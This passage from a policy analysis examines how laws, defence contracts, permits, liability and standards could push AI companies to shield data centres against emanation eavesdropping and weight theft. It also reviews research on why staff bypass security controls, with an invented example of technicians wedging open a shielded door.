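New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It has one advantage over California's law: it gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. That regulator has policed cybersecurity for almost a decade (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The regulator might add the detail that the legislature left out, though it would need new expertise to judge a shielded room.

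*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) proposes giving federal agencies the power to set minimum safety measures and enforce them. Congress has not given them that power. In late August 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, was still waiting for a committee to work through its text (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

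The president has moved faster than Congress, but partly in secret. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, led to a federal framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. If a licence depended on physical security, companies could have a strong reason to pay for it. But they would find it hard to design a building to meet a secret requirement unless the government showed it to them early enough.

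### Defence contracts

The strongest published measure is the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. It directs the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires, and then require contractors to follow it. The requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do. For the most capable systems, the strictest tier must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

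Unlike the state laws, this sets a level of protection. It could also lead to shielding, because national security systems include those that handle classified information, and agencies consider TEMPEST measures for those systems site by site. But the clause about the strictest tier uses the phrase "cyber threat actors", and a department that wanted to avoid a dispute over buildings could read it as mainly about software.

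Section 1513 binds the department rather than the companies until the department changes its contract rules. Congress asked for a progress update within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will go into the standard defence contract rules and into an existing programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity.

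A buyer's refusal to sign a contract works in much the same way as NSA's refusal to authorise COMLOGNET, the military network whose designers had to fix its leaks first. In both cases the supplier wants something only the other side can give. The other side can wait until the problem is fixed, and the delay costs the supplier money or time. It doesn't have to prove that anyone is listening, calculate a fine or go to court. The pressure also comes before the system enters service, when a fault is cheaper to correct.

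The comparison has limits, because COMLOGNET's designers had no alternative to the NSA, while AI companies have millions of other customers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Shielding 1,000 racks to the SL5 draft's specification could cost nearly $200 million if the total were ten times MIRI's upper estimate for parts, and a company might decide that the contract wasn't worth it.

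Anthropic has already shown that a leading developer can do without the Pentagon's business. It fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on military use of its models, and in May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other technology companies. Although the dispute had nothing to do with physical security, a physical security rule that applies only to contractors would not cover a developer in Anthropic's position.

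The department also needs the product, whereas NSA was judging a network someone else would run. The agreements signed in May were meant to get advanced models onto classified networks soon. An official under pressure to deploy a model may accept a promise to improve the building later. NSA itself was more lenient with CRITICOM, the network it depended on.

Another weakness of section 1513, and one that matters more for shielding, is that it covers only systems the department acquires, including their weights. If the department buys the same model that the public uses, protecting the military copy is of little use unless the company also protects the other copies. The rule could therefore improve security at the company's ordinary data centres. But the SL5 draft is mainly for models that a company keeps to itself because they can do AI research, and section 1513 doesn't protect those unless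 the department buys them.

Some contractors may also sign contracts without meeting the security requirements in them. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* says that some companies accepted earlier defence security requirements without spending the time and money to understand them, while others invested early and gained an advantage over their competitors. The law firm expects the same with AI. If the firm is right, the Pentagon will need to inspect buildings as well as read contracts.

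Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill in October 2026 that would add reporting duties for AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these contractors would have to tell the Pentagon about their security measures and who has access to their weights, and confirm at least every 90 days that the information was still correct. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, even if no one had been hurt. The bill offers only voluntary guidance on what the security measures should be. Even so, an official reading a contractor's description every three months would probably notice if it left out the physical security of the building.

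### Standards that could give the rules some content

A rule that requires "adequate" or "appropriate" security needs a standard to define those words. The Foundation for American Innovation's (FAI) gap analysis found that few shielding standards are available outside classified settings. AI companies must therefore either treat their buildings like ordinary data centres or do what FAI calls "improvise bespoke control sets". Inspectors have no agreed way to assess improvised controls.

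The US standards agency, NIST, published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) in July 2026. It covers the computing environment (access, management, computation and storage). It suggests that some high-security data centres could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, and it mentions side channels between customers who share machines. The draft does not cover the site's perimeter, the building, or its power and cooling. NIST plans to cover these in a related project, where any advice on shielding would presumably go.

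NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it often becomes compulsory for those that sell to the government. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, cites NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal contract rules require some suppliers to follow. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to draw on the same series of documents. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they take account of national standards, and the European code requires them to report how far their security matches relevant guidance, including RAND's. A good standard for buildings could therefore strengthen several laws without new legislation.

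People are already working on the missing parts. The programme for a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) included a talk by Tomlinson, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on a data centre security framework. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a standard for Security Level 3 (SL3). That standard probably won't require shielding, because RAND's scheme first addresses emanations at SL4, but it may still help by giving companies and inspectors a common way to check the basics.

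In the most relevant talk, Luis Cosio of the SL5 project presented AI705, which adapts the government's construction rules for SCIFs to AI data centres. It covers secure work areas and protection against emanations. This is the kind of document the gap analysis found missing, but it has no legal force, and a private project can't make it binding.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds | Sets a level of protection? | Reaches physical controls? |
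|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Companies that choose to follow it | Partly. The company names the attackers, but some measures are compulsory | Yes, for entry and inspections |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | No | Only if the company promises them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers active in New York | No, after the amendments | Possibly, through later regulations |
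| Section 1513 | Enacted, with contract rules to follow | The Pentagon now, its AI contractors later | Yes | Yes, in details the Pentagon must write |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more | No | Through reporting only |
| NIST's SP 800-239 | Draft | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | No | Not buildings |

### Permits and public money

Earlier access to electricity could be worth much more to a large AI company than a defence contract. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones" where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large data centres. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against foreign states.

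The institute argues that spending on security would no longer put a company behind its rivals if that spending also got the company its power plant sooner. It estimated that electricity for a data centre costs only about 5 percent as much as building and equipping it, when that cost is spread over four years. Getting power sooner would therefore be a much better reward than getting it cheaply, especially since a new transmission line takes ten years on average.

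By the earlier figures, each month of delay costs a company with $4 billion of idle racks about $67 million. A permit that saved it three months would be worth about $200 million, enough to pay for shielding even if it cost ten times MIRI's upper estimate. If the company could have delayed its order for the racks instead of leaving them idle, the permit would save it less on hardware, but it would still gain three months of business.

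The Biden administration tried a version of this bargain in January 2025, when it opened federal land to AI data centres and attached some security requirements. The institute judged the requirements too weak to protect strategically important models. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* still called for a federal framework that would ease construction and update data centre security.

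The government has less bargaining power once it has issued a permit, so it would need to withhold something else, such as permission to connect to the power supply, until an inspector had seen the finished building. Strict terms could also drive companies abroad. The institute notes that Gulf states offer cheap energy and investment, and it thinks data centres there would be easier targets for thieves than American ones. The reward for accepting the terms therefore has to be large enough that companies still choose a secure American site.

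Subsidies work best for equipment that no single company wants to develop for everyone else. IAPS suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, appoint programme managers for AI hardware security and the physical supply chain. It also proposes small-business grants and prizes. This money could pay for chips that resist physical probing, or for a cheap standard power filter to replace handmade ones. But a cheaper filter won't persuade a company to install a shielded room if it dislikes them because they slow down repairs.

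### Liability and insurance

A more direct way to correct underinvestment is to make a company pay for the harm its stolen model does to other people. SB 53 doesn't do this. It lets the attorney general fine a company for breaking the reporting rules or its own framework, but the fine isn't based on the damage from a theft. Victims could sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company was careless, that its carelessness let a thief get the weights, and that the stolen copy caused the harm.

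In the earlier example, a theft would cost the company $10 billion and other people $90 billion. If the company were also liable for other people's losses, its optimal spending on security would rise from $131 million to $437 million.

But many thefts would never come to light. If the victims could discover and prove only one in ten, the company would pay $9 billion of their losses on average, and its optimal spending would rise only to about $185 million. Eavesdropping is especially hard to detect, so liability would encourage shielding less than defences against attacks that are easier to detect. A company also can't pay more than it is worth, and paying $90 billion would bankrupt most companies.

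An insurer could act earlier by charging a lower premium to a company with shielded rooms, as it might for a building with sprinklers. To set the discount, it would have to estimate how often spies steal keys by picking up signals that leak from data centres. There is no public record of such thefts to base an estimate on, as fire insurers have for fires. One stolen model could also lead to claims far beyond what an insurer could pay. Insurance can't do much until the law changes, because a company that isn't liable for other people's losses has little reason to insure against them.

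### Agreement between companies

If the leading companies adopted the same controls at the same time, none would fall behind the others by adopting them. They would also have more influence over suppliers. FAI notes that buyers have limited bargaining power because so few companies make AI hardware, and a chip maker is more likely to add a security feature if several large customers specify it together.

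Even a perfect agreement would solve only part of the problem. In the earlier example, removing the cost of delay would raise a company's spending from $90 million to $131 million. That is still far less than the $437 million that would be best for society, because the company would still ignore most of the harm to others.

Companies may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, September 2026).

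The suit probably has little direct bearing on a shared standard for shielded buildings. The plaintiffs object to an alleged agreement about the pace of development. A specification for walls and filters does not limit what a company sells, what it charges or when it releases a model. The legal risk would be greater if the companies agreed to hold back new models until all of them reached a certain security level, because a deal between competitors would then make customers wait longer.

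The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about any discussion of security with rivals. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

It is safer for the companies to help write a standard in public and each decide separately whether to follow it. NIST's workshop was close to this, with speakers from Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, RAND and the SL5 project. If the Pentagon then put the standard into its contracts, the companies would not need an agreement because the government would be setting the condition.

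### Building the controls in

All of these levers work better before a building is built. Guo and Tomlinson recommend considering security from the start because it lowers the cost of fixing problems and of later maintenance. In a shielded room, for example, an engineer can move a doorway or a cooling pipe on a drawing before construction, but afterwards workers have to cut through a wall and shut down the machines on the other side.

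A company that isn't sure it will ever need shielding can build it in now for *C* or wait. If it waits, it pays nothing unless it turns out to need the shielding, in which case it pays *C* plus the cost of shutting down its racks, *D*. It should build the shielding in now if the chance of needing it is greater than *C* / (*C* + *D*).

The table applies this rule to the same $4 billion of racks, with each month of closure costing $67 million. The first two prices are MIRI's estimates for the parts, and the third is ten times the higher estimate.

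| Price of the shielding | Closure for a retrofit | Build it in if the chance of needing it is above |
|---|---|---|
| $4.4 million | One month | 6% |
| $18.8 million | One month | 22% |
| $188 million | One month | 74% |
| $188 million | Six months | 32% |

So cheap shielding is worth building in even for a company that thinks it will probably never need it. Expensive shielding is a closer decision, which depends on how long a retrofit would take. The table slightly overstates the case for building early because it leaves out the slower repairs that staff would have to put up with if the shielding turned out to be unnecessary. It also understates that case by assuming that a company that needs shielding can safely go without it until the retrofit is done.

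A company can also prepare a site for shielding without installing it. It might leave enough space around the racks for enclosures, bring all cables and pipes in at a few points, and put the most sensitive machines in the middle of the site. These choices cost little at the design stage but are very hard to change later. They would also shorten the closure if the company decided to add the metal. Another chance to add it comes when old racks are replaced, because the hall is already empty and the work causes no extra downtime if the builders finish before the new machines arrive.

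Companies are building data centres before the government has written the security rules for them. The largest US technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing this year, but NIST's draft doesn't cover buildings and Congress gave the Pentagon no deadline for its framework. Every data centre finished before the requirements appear will need a retrofit or an exemption. Anthropic, which says it is now building its own data centres, may have to settle their layout before it knows what its customers or regulators will require.

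### Objections to compulsory controls

One objection is that officials may require the wrong thing. American agencies spent heavily on shielding at home long after it had stopped making sense there, and a rule requiring 100 decibels of shielding in every AI data centre could repeat the mistake. To avoid this, the European code lets companies replace a listed measure with an equally good one, and section 1513 makes the Pentagon match its requirements to the risk.

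But flexible rules let a company conclude that the cheapest option is good enough. Electricity companies had this freedom after the Metcalf attack, and they assessed their risks inconsistently. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to specify the attacker that a site must withstand, and for an independent specialist to assess each site against that attacker. The company could then choose between shielding, distance and other measures, but could not plan for a weaker attacker.

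Compulsory controls may also favour large companies. The price of shielding parts rises with the number of racks, but even a small site needs guards, escorts and specialists. Freshfields observed that early compliers gained an advantage in the defence market, which puts later arrivals at a disadvantage. Lawmakers have responded by easing the rules for smaller firms. SB 53's framework rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the European code allows simpler procedures for small companies.

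However, a developer's revenue doesn't matter to spies. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. The European code has a better exemption, which frees a company from the security commitment if its model is weaker than one anyone can download. Small developers with dangerous models could rent space in a shared, shielded data centre instead of building their own, but they would then need protection from one another as well as from spies.

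The most serious objection to security rules is that they would slow American research while foreign competitors carried on. Congress took this objection seriously enough to order the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower development when it writes its requirements. If a rule applied to every American company, none would lose ground to the others, but all would still be at a disadvantage to Chinese companies. Weak American security would also help a Chinese company, though, if it could steal American models.

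The objection is much stronger against some physical controls than others. Isolated networks change how researchers work every day, and could make it impractical to train a model across several sites. Shielding installed during construction makes some repairs slower but doesn't otherwise delay experiments. Lawmakers could therefore require now that new data centres for the most advanced models be built ready for shielding, and wait to require isolated networks until a company has a model dangerous enough to justify the delay.

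## What keeps staff from bypassing a burdensome control?

Staff are more likely to keep using a control if it barely slows their work and someone outside their team quickly finds out when it is off. General training seems to help much less. A law or contract can make a company install a shielded door, but technicians decide many times a day whether to shut it. Boak told his students that if NSA failed to get its systems used, it was protecting "nothing but our professional reputation".

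Most research on how staff bypass security controls comes from ordinary offices, where people get around password rules, encrypted drives and software bans. This research is better evidence of why people bypass security than of how often a technician would prop open a shielded door.

### Why people work round security

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his down because the system made him choose a new one every month. The monthly change was meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but it led to written copies that could be stolen. People who had to work around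 one security rule also lost respect for the others.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees at two large companies. They proposed that people have a limited budget of effort for security and that each rule uses up some of it. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide presentation on the idea, a rule's perceived burden matters more than its measurable burden. The pilots in Vietnam who greatly overestimated NESTOR's delay are an example. If the idea is right, phone bans, escorts and slow doors all draw on the same budget, so an AI company might get staff to shut a door more often by dropping an unrelated rule that achieves little.

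*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 said security had blocked their main task, and 43 had resorted to unapproved methods. One employee's colleagues taught him to rename files so that the company's filter would let them through. Thirteen described people using a colleague's account while they waited for their own. One newcomer waited about four months and got his access when he was about to leave.

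Kirlappos and colleagues call these workarounds "shadow security", because the employees were often trying to be careful in their own way. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them, which he admitted wasn't perfect. Line managers tended to go along with the workarounds because they valued productivity too. Eight employees said nothing happened when they reported security problems, so a lack of complaints may mean that staff have given up complaining.

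Staff have continued to bypass controls as technology has changed. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 375 American educators who used software their institutions had not provided, along with 21 administrators. Fewer than a third of the educators knew of any policy on such software, and 22 knew they were breaking one. Seven administrators had recommended unapproved software themselves. All 62 educators who distrusted one of their apps kept using it, so knowing about a risk did not stop them. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) cites surveys in which most employees used generative AI for work, often without their employer's approval.

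This evidence has weaknesses, since Sasse co-wrote all three older studies, the samples were small, and many participants were volunteers. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 interviews, also blames the conflict between security and productive work, but it probably draws on many of the same conversations as the 2014 study. People who break a rule also have an obvious reason to blame the rule.

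Staff don't bypass controls only because the controls obstruct their work. In the survey by Kelso and colleagues, 117 educators chose outside software over an alternative their institution offered, mostly because the outside software was more familiar or the official version seemed outdated. Still, operators of the KW-26 cipher machine and users of NESTOR behaved in much the same way decades earlier, so the basic finding is believable.

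### Do training and warnings work?

The best test of training comes from phishing, in which attackers send emails to trick people into clicking a harmful link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system received ten kinds of fake phishing email over eight months. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course were no less likely to click. Giving people a lesson immediately after they clicked lowered the average failure rate by only 2 percent. People closed more than half of these lessons within ten seconds.

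*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at another company, found that phishing exercises helped mainly by reminding people of the danger, and that the lessons' content added little. But clicking on a phishing link is a mistake, while a technician who wedges a door open does so knowingly. He doesn't need to be taught to recognise an open door, though reminding him why it should stay shut might help.

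Specific warnings do better than general courses. Of the 107 educators who told Kelso and colleagues that their institution had warned them about unapproved software, 33 said they had changed their behaviour, though this was self-reported. In the 2014 study, 56 of the 118 employees named communication about security as the main reason they behaved securely, often meaning a talk with their manager or colleagues.

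People also behave better when they can see the threat. Adams and Sasse found that the construction company's staff took exemplary care of their own passwords because the company's poor security made the dangers obvious. A manager who doubted that hacking was a problem said he had never seen any. Radio eavesdropping is even harder to see. A company could show its staff what a receiver outside picks up when the door is open, but NSA found that the effect of such demonstrations soon wore off.

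### Matching the remedy to the lapse

If staff leave doors open, the company can install doors that close on their own. Adamo Security's *An overview of the ICD 705 requirements*, a vendor's guide to doors for SCIFs, calls for a closer that cannot hold the door open. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) also requires high-security alarm switches and a record of who disarms the alarm.

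An intruder alarm has to be off while people work inside, which is when they would prop the door open. A shielded hall therefore needs another sensor that alerts someone outside the maintenance team when the door has been open longer than a set time. That time must be long enough for ordinary use, or the alarm will sound so often that people ignore it.

If staff switch off a protection, as most KW-26 installations did, it needs a setting that nobody on site can change. A cable that physically cannot carry much data is harder to change than a software limit. But the KW-26 operators had a real problem with distant printers, and a fixed setting might have made them refuse the machine. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls can stop workarounds but alienate staff. A company should test a setting under real working conditions before making it permanent.

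Waivers should have end dates, and someone should count them. Boak gave no end date or count for the Flexowriter typewriters that stayed in use at interception sites. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets the rules for SCIFs, now asks for both. Under ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a waiver request must state why the mission needs the waiver and exactly which requirements the site will not meet. The agency must report an approved waiver to a central office within 30 days. ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) adds that the site's accreditation letter must list each unmet standard and give the date by which the site is due to meet it.

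A waiver can also make a SCIF harder to share, because other agencies must accept one that fully meets the standards but don't have to accept one with a waiver. This gives officials a reason to fix a fault even if they don't expect spying. ODNI's *ICS 705-1* (2010) reserves waivers for "extraordinary circumstances". These documents show what agencies are supposed to do, but the number of waivers they grant is not public.

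Unannounced inspections can catch what a sensor misses, such as a phone in a pocket or a cable pushed through a vent. They work better against habits than against occasional lapses. If a door is open for half of the working day, four visits at random times have a 94 percent chance of finding it open at least once. If it is open for a tenth of the day, even 12 visits have only a 72 percent chance. ODNI requires a re-evaluation at least every five years, which is far too infrequent to stop staff from leaving a door open.

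A shield can also fail when everyone follows the rules, because door seals wear out and builders add new cable holes. Finding these faults requires a receiver outside the wall, like the mobile equipment NSA used around Fort Meade. Under ODNI's standards, a certified TEMPEST specialist must verify a SCIF's countermeasures before accreditation, and later re-evaluations also cover TEMPEST. Measurements also help in judging waivers, because they show how much a site leaks without the waived protection.

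None of these measures makes the work easier. If people dislike a room enough to avoid it, as critics predicted for the CIA's Meat Locker, the company needs to improve the room. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, by the designers Bonham and Brown, argues that designers must now consider the people inside as well as the technical specifications. Comfort helps with recruitment, but convenience probably matters more for compliance. Nineteen employees in the 2014 study said they followed rules that took little effort or came with some other change. One worked in a new wing without assigned desks, where people had to clear away their papers because someone else might sit there the next day.

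### Who approves the building, and who grants exceptions?

Government officials approve US intelligence facilities. ODNI's 2010 directive lets the head of an agency accredit its SCIFs and grant waivers, or delegate either duty. If the head delegates both, they must go to different people, and the accrediting official can request a waiver but not approve it. According to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), the certified TEMPEST specialist is also a government employee and has the final say on protection against emanations.

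The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the company's chief security officer or the site security manager accredit the facility. In a SCIF, the site security manager helps the accrediting official assess threats and choose countermeasures. Under the draft, the manager could approve a facility that he or she had helped to plan. The draft's section on facilities does not say who may grant exceptions. A company that adopts the government's building standards could also adopt its separation of jobs, for example by having the security chief accredit the facility and a board committee approve any exceptions.

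There are good reasons to let the company decide. Its staff know the machines and can judge a new cooling pipe or rack design in days. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months, and a queue for government inspectors could make that impossible. Spangler and Adler criticize government accreditation in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, accusing agencies of "vulnerability chasing" when they should be weighing risks against costs. Officials can be lenient too, as the Flexowriter waivers showed.

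The case against self-accreditation is that the security chief works for the people who lose money when the hall stands idle. By the earlier estimate, a company with $4 billion of racks loses about $2.2 million each idle day. Few site managers would find it easy to delay the opening by a week over a faulty door seal, since that would cost their employer about $15 million. Customers and the government would also have only the company's word that the hall was secure.

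Besides a checklist, an outside accreditor would need to be able to enter without notice, read the door logs and the waiver file, and bring specialists with their own receivers. It would need to know which foreign services might be listening, which probably requires security clearances. Its fee should not depend on the result. It would also need something to withhold, as NSA had with the COMLOGNET network.

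Such an accreditor would itself be a target, because its files would list the weak points of every site it had visited. The best arrangement may be one in which the company's security chief handles routine changes, while an outsider carries out surprise inspections and must approve any waiver that lasts more than a month.

### An invented example: the door to the hall

In this invented example, a company has a shielded hall with 1,000 racks worth $4 billion. The hall has one heavy door, and the spare parts are in a store outside. Technicians inside cannot phone the vendor because the rules ban wireless devices. Two technicians, who must always work together, make 12 repairs a day and go through the door six times for each. Opening and sealing the door adds 100 seconds each time, or two hours a day.

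If each technician costs $100 an hour, the company loses $400 a day in working time. Each of the 12 daily repairs also keeps one rack idle for an extra ten minutes, which adds about $180 a day in total. Together these losses come to roughly $210,000 a year, which is trivial for the company, but the technicians spend a quarter of an eight-hour shift waiting at a door.

| When | What happens | What could stop it |
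|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | The technicians complain about the door, and nobody replies | A manager times the repairs, moves the spare parts inside and installs a wired phone |
| Week 6 | They wedge the door open during a long repair | A sensor alerts the security team after two minutes |
| Month 3 | The site manager, who also accredited the hall, signs an open-ended waiver for "urgent repairs" | A different official must approve it, and it covers only named repairs and expires after 30 days |
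| Month 5 | The door alarm sounds at every repair, so the control room sets its delay to eight hours | Only head office can change the delay |
| Month 8 | Staff call every repair urgent, and new technicians learn to wedge the door on their first day | An inspector arrives unannounced and counts how often staff have used the waiver |
| Month 12 | The annual report lists a fully shielded hall with one waiver | A specialist measures the signals outside during a normal shift |

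The company can act most easily when it gets the complaint in week 2, because the technicians still want to follow the rule. By month 8, it would have to discipline people for doing what their manager had allowed.

The damage from leaving the door open depends on what the company is protecting. Suppose a spy has a receiver nearby and has planted a transmitter that sends 100,000 bits per second, the fastest rate considered earlier. The spy could receive an encryption key the first time anyone opened the door. Sending the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take 65 days of continuous transmission, or about 195 eight-hour shifts with the door open, so staff would have to leave it open habitually to expose them.

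To protect the keys, the company could pause every machine in the hall whenever the door opens. If each of the 72 daily openings caused a one-minute pause, the idle hardware would cost about $110,000 a day. A second shielded door would almost certainly be cheaper. The SL5 draft already requires two interlocking doors at each entrance, and if the builder shields both, one can always stay shut. The space between them has to be big enough for a repair cart, or technicians will soon look for a way to wedge both doors open.
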